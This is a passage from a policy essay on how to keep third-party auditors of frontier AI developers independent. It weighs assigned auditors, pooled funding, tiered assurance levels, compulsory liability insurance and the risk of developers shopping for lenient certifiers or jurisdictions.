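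An agency overseeing certifiers might miss lenient ones if it is weak, or choose to ignore them if it has been captured. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI evaluation centre, and expects the cost of expert staff to limit CAISI more than computing power would. CAISI would have to hire people from the companies it oversees, and some of them would hope to go back. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, adds that if a public body had enough expertise and independence to police private verifiers, there would be much less reason to use them.

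That is a serious objection to ratings, because officials must judge whose technical reasoning is better in order to rate evaluators. It is a weaker objection to assignment, which requires a list of qualified firms, a register of conflicts of interest and a fair draw, all of which officials could publish. A new agency could start with assignment and add ratings once it had some back-checks to base them on.

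Secrecy also makes it harder to rate auditors. The public version of METR's November assessment leaves out most of its best evidence, so the agency would have to read the unredacted version to judge the reasoning. Ratings would also shrink the pool of auditors. If only two of the four auditors in the example earned a high rating, they would have room for only four of the six developers.

Pooled funding looks easier to apply. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a fund that would select and pay assessors. Even at the low end, six companies would raise $60 million a year, enough to pay for six audits at $5 million each and leave half the money to train evaluators. However, the developers must not control the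 fund, or they could jointly choose lenient assessors. Under the plan, an industry body would start the fund, but an independent nonprofit would run it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues link the depth of an audit to the independence of the auditor. Their cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Length | Cost | Main independence conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts |
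| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, several sources of income, published terms |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the developer; an oversight body sees the full report |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't choose an auditor for accepting less access or weaker publication rights. An oversight body modelled on the PCAOB would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

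A developer could still shop for a level, so every certificate should state its level prominently. It is also awkward that developers stop paying their auditors only at level 3, which is not yet technically feasible, when an agency could collect the fees for a level 1 audit today. Brundage and colleagues themselves wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client commonly counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the six developers would get almost 17% of its fees from each, on average. An auditor with two frontier clients paying $1 million each would need total fees of at least $6.7 million to keep each client under 15%, so at least $4.7 million would have to come from other clients. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier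 AI may need a higher limit.

The shortage of experts is the biggest obstacle to this plan. Six teams of six people could probably manage level 2, but if level 3 took 30 people per developer, six developers would need 180, a large share of the present field. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics and pairing specialists with large professional firms. Secrecy makes the shortage worse, because developers worry that a shared auditor will leak their methods to a rival, and the usual solution of a separate team for each client takes more people.

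Some of the people behind the plan could benefit from it. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that funders of the lead author's institute include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. These ties are a reason to have someone else decide which auditors meet the independence conditions, though they don't make the conditions less useful.

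### Where Fathom would keep competition

Fathom has long promoted a competitive market of verifiers, but it now thinks competition suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification must be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model. For ordinary harm to people and property, Fathom prefers a voluntary system that rewards developers with customers, legal clarity and access to insurance. It still wants a growing number of verifiers in both systems.

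The distinction makes sense if customers are also the likely victims. A hospital buying a diagnostic system has reason to prefer a demanding verifier, because its own patients would suffer from a lax one. Weil points out that much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product, so customers have less reason to pay for a strict check. Connecticut is trying the voluntary approach with a pilot that can license up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

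Fathom leaves open whether there should be one verifier or several, a choice that matters most where verification is compulsory. With only one, developers can't shop for leniency, but everyone depends on that verifier's honesty, and a weak agency may be unable to replace it. If there were enough experts, assigning developers to several verifiers would prevent shopping without relying on a single verifier.

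A verifier that does compulsory assessments for a developer should not also do voluntary certification for it. One firm might otherwise check the same model under both systems, since a model that writes marketing copy for a shop may also be capable of helping an attacker. Suppose the firm earns $4 million a year from the developer for voluntary certificates and $1 million for the compulsory assessment. Even if the agency controls the compulsory contract, the developer can still threaten to end the voluntary one.

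### Insurers instead of verifiers

Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, would replace verifiers that developers choose with compulsory liability insurance. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the developer, or hire evaluators to do it, and could make cover conditional on safety improvements. A developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims.

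Suppose a developer must carry $5 billion of insurance and has a 2% chance each year of an accident that uses all of it. The insurer can expect to pay $100 million a year on average. If it trusted a lenient evaluator who put the chance at 0.5%, it would set aside $25 million and lose an average of $75 million a year, so it has a strong reason to hire an accurate evaluator. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down.

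The incentive nearly disappears for the largest disasters. Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe also has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's is only $5 million, because it never pays more than $5 billion. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year to prevent the catastrophe.

Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover such losses. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. All frontier developers might also share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. He adds that many precautions against ordinary accidents, such as better security and containment, also make catastrophes less likely. That is probably true of catastrophes involving a stolen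 model, but an insurer could still neglect a danger that has never produced a small claim.

Insurers might also misprice the risk or refuse to cover it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic about pricing. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Trout, who works for the AI Underwriting Company, also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more doubtful, because insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify clients' security. A law could force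 frontier developers to open their systems to insurers, but insurers would still lack that kind of long experience with AI risks.

A rich developer might avoid outside insurers by setting up its own, known as a captive. Trout says Google and Microsoft already use captives. A developer that insured itself against AI accidents this way would be assessing itself, which is the simplest form of certifier shopping, so a compulsory insurance law would have to exclude captives. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each member would pay towards the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful.

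Liability rules also have to be clear. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that insurers can't price AI risk until governments set liability standards. Trout warns that without clear rules, insurers may spend money on lawyers who hide evidence of negligence instead of on preventing harm. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) argues that strict liability for auditors, an idea first proposed for financial markets, doesn't suit AI.

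### Choosing a lenient country

A developer that can't replace a strict certifier might look for a more lenient jurisdiction, as some ship owners do when they register their ships in another country. The easiest way to avoid strict certification is to stay out of voluntary schemes. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for outside evaluators.

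Governments can make it expensive for developers to leave by applying the rules to every model sold in their territory, wherever the developer trained it. A company with $3 billion a year in American sales wouldn't give them up to avoid a $5 million audit. But it might move some work abroad if a strict auditor could delay its best model everywhere for a year. Rules based on sales also don't cover what happens before a sale, and Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. A government could cover that period by allowing a sale only if an approved evaluator had access during training.

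The evaluator might not get access. Chinese law requires companies to store important data in China and restricts its transfer abroad, while American rules can block deals that would give certain countries access to AI technology. Brundage and colleagues would like several governments to endorse the same oversight body, with some variation in its standards. That seems achievable among allies, but rivals may not trust each other's auditors with their most valuable models.

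Developers could also shop between US states. If one state licensed a lenient verifier and the others accepted its certificates, developers everywhere could use it, much as a device maker can choose any qualified notified body in the EU. Anthropic's framework would let states keep their own rules unless Congress passed a strong federal law. A state that kept its own rules could reject another state's certificate if it came without the handover file, which would include the names of any verifiers that had already turned the developer down.
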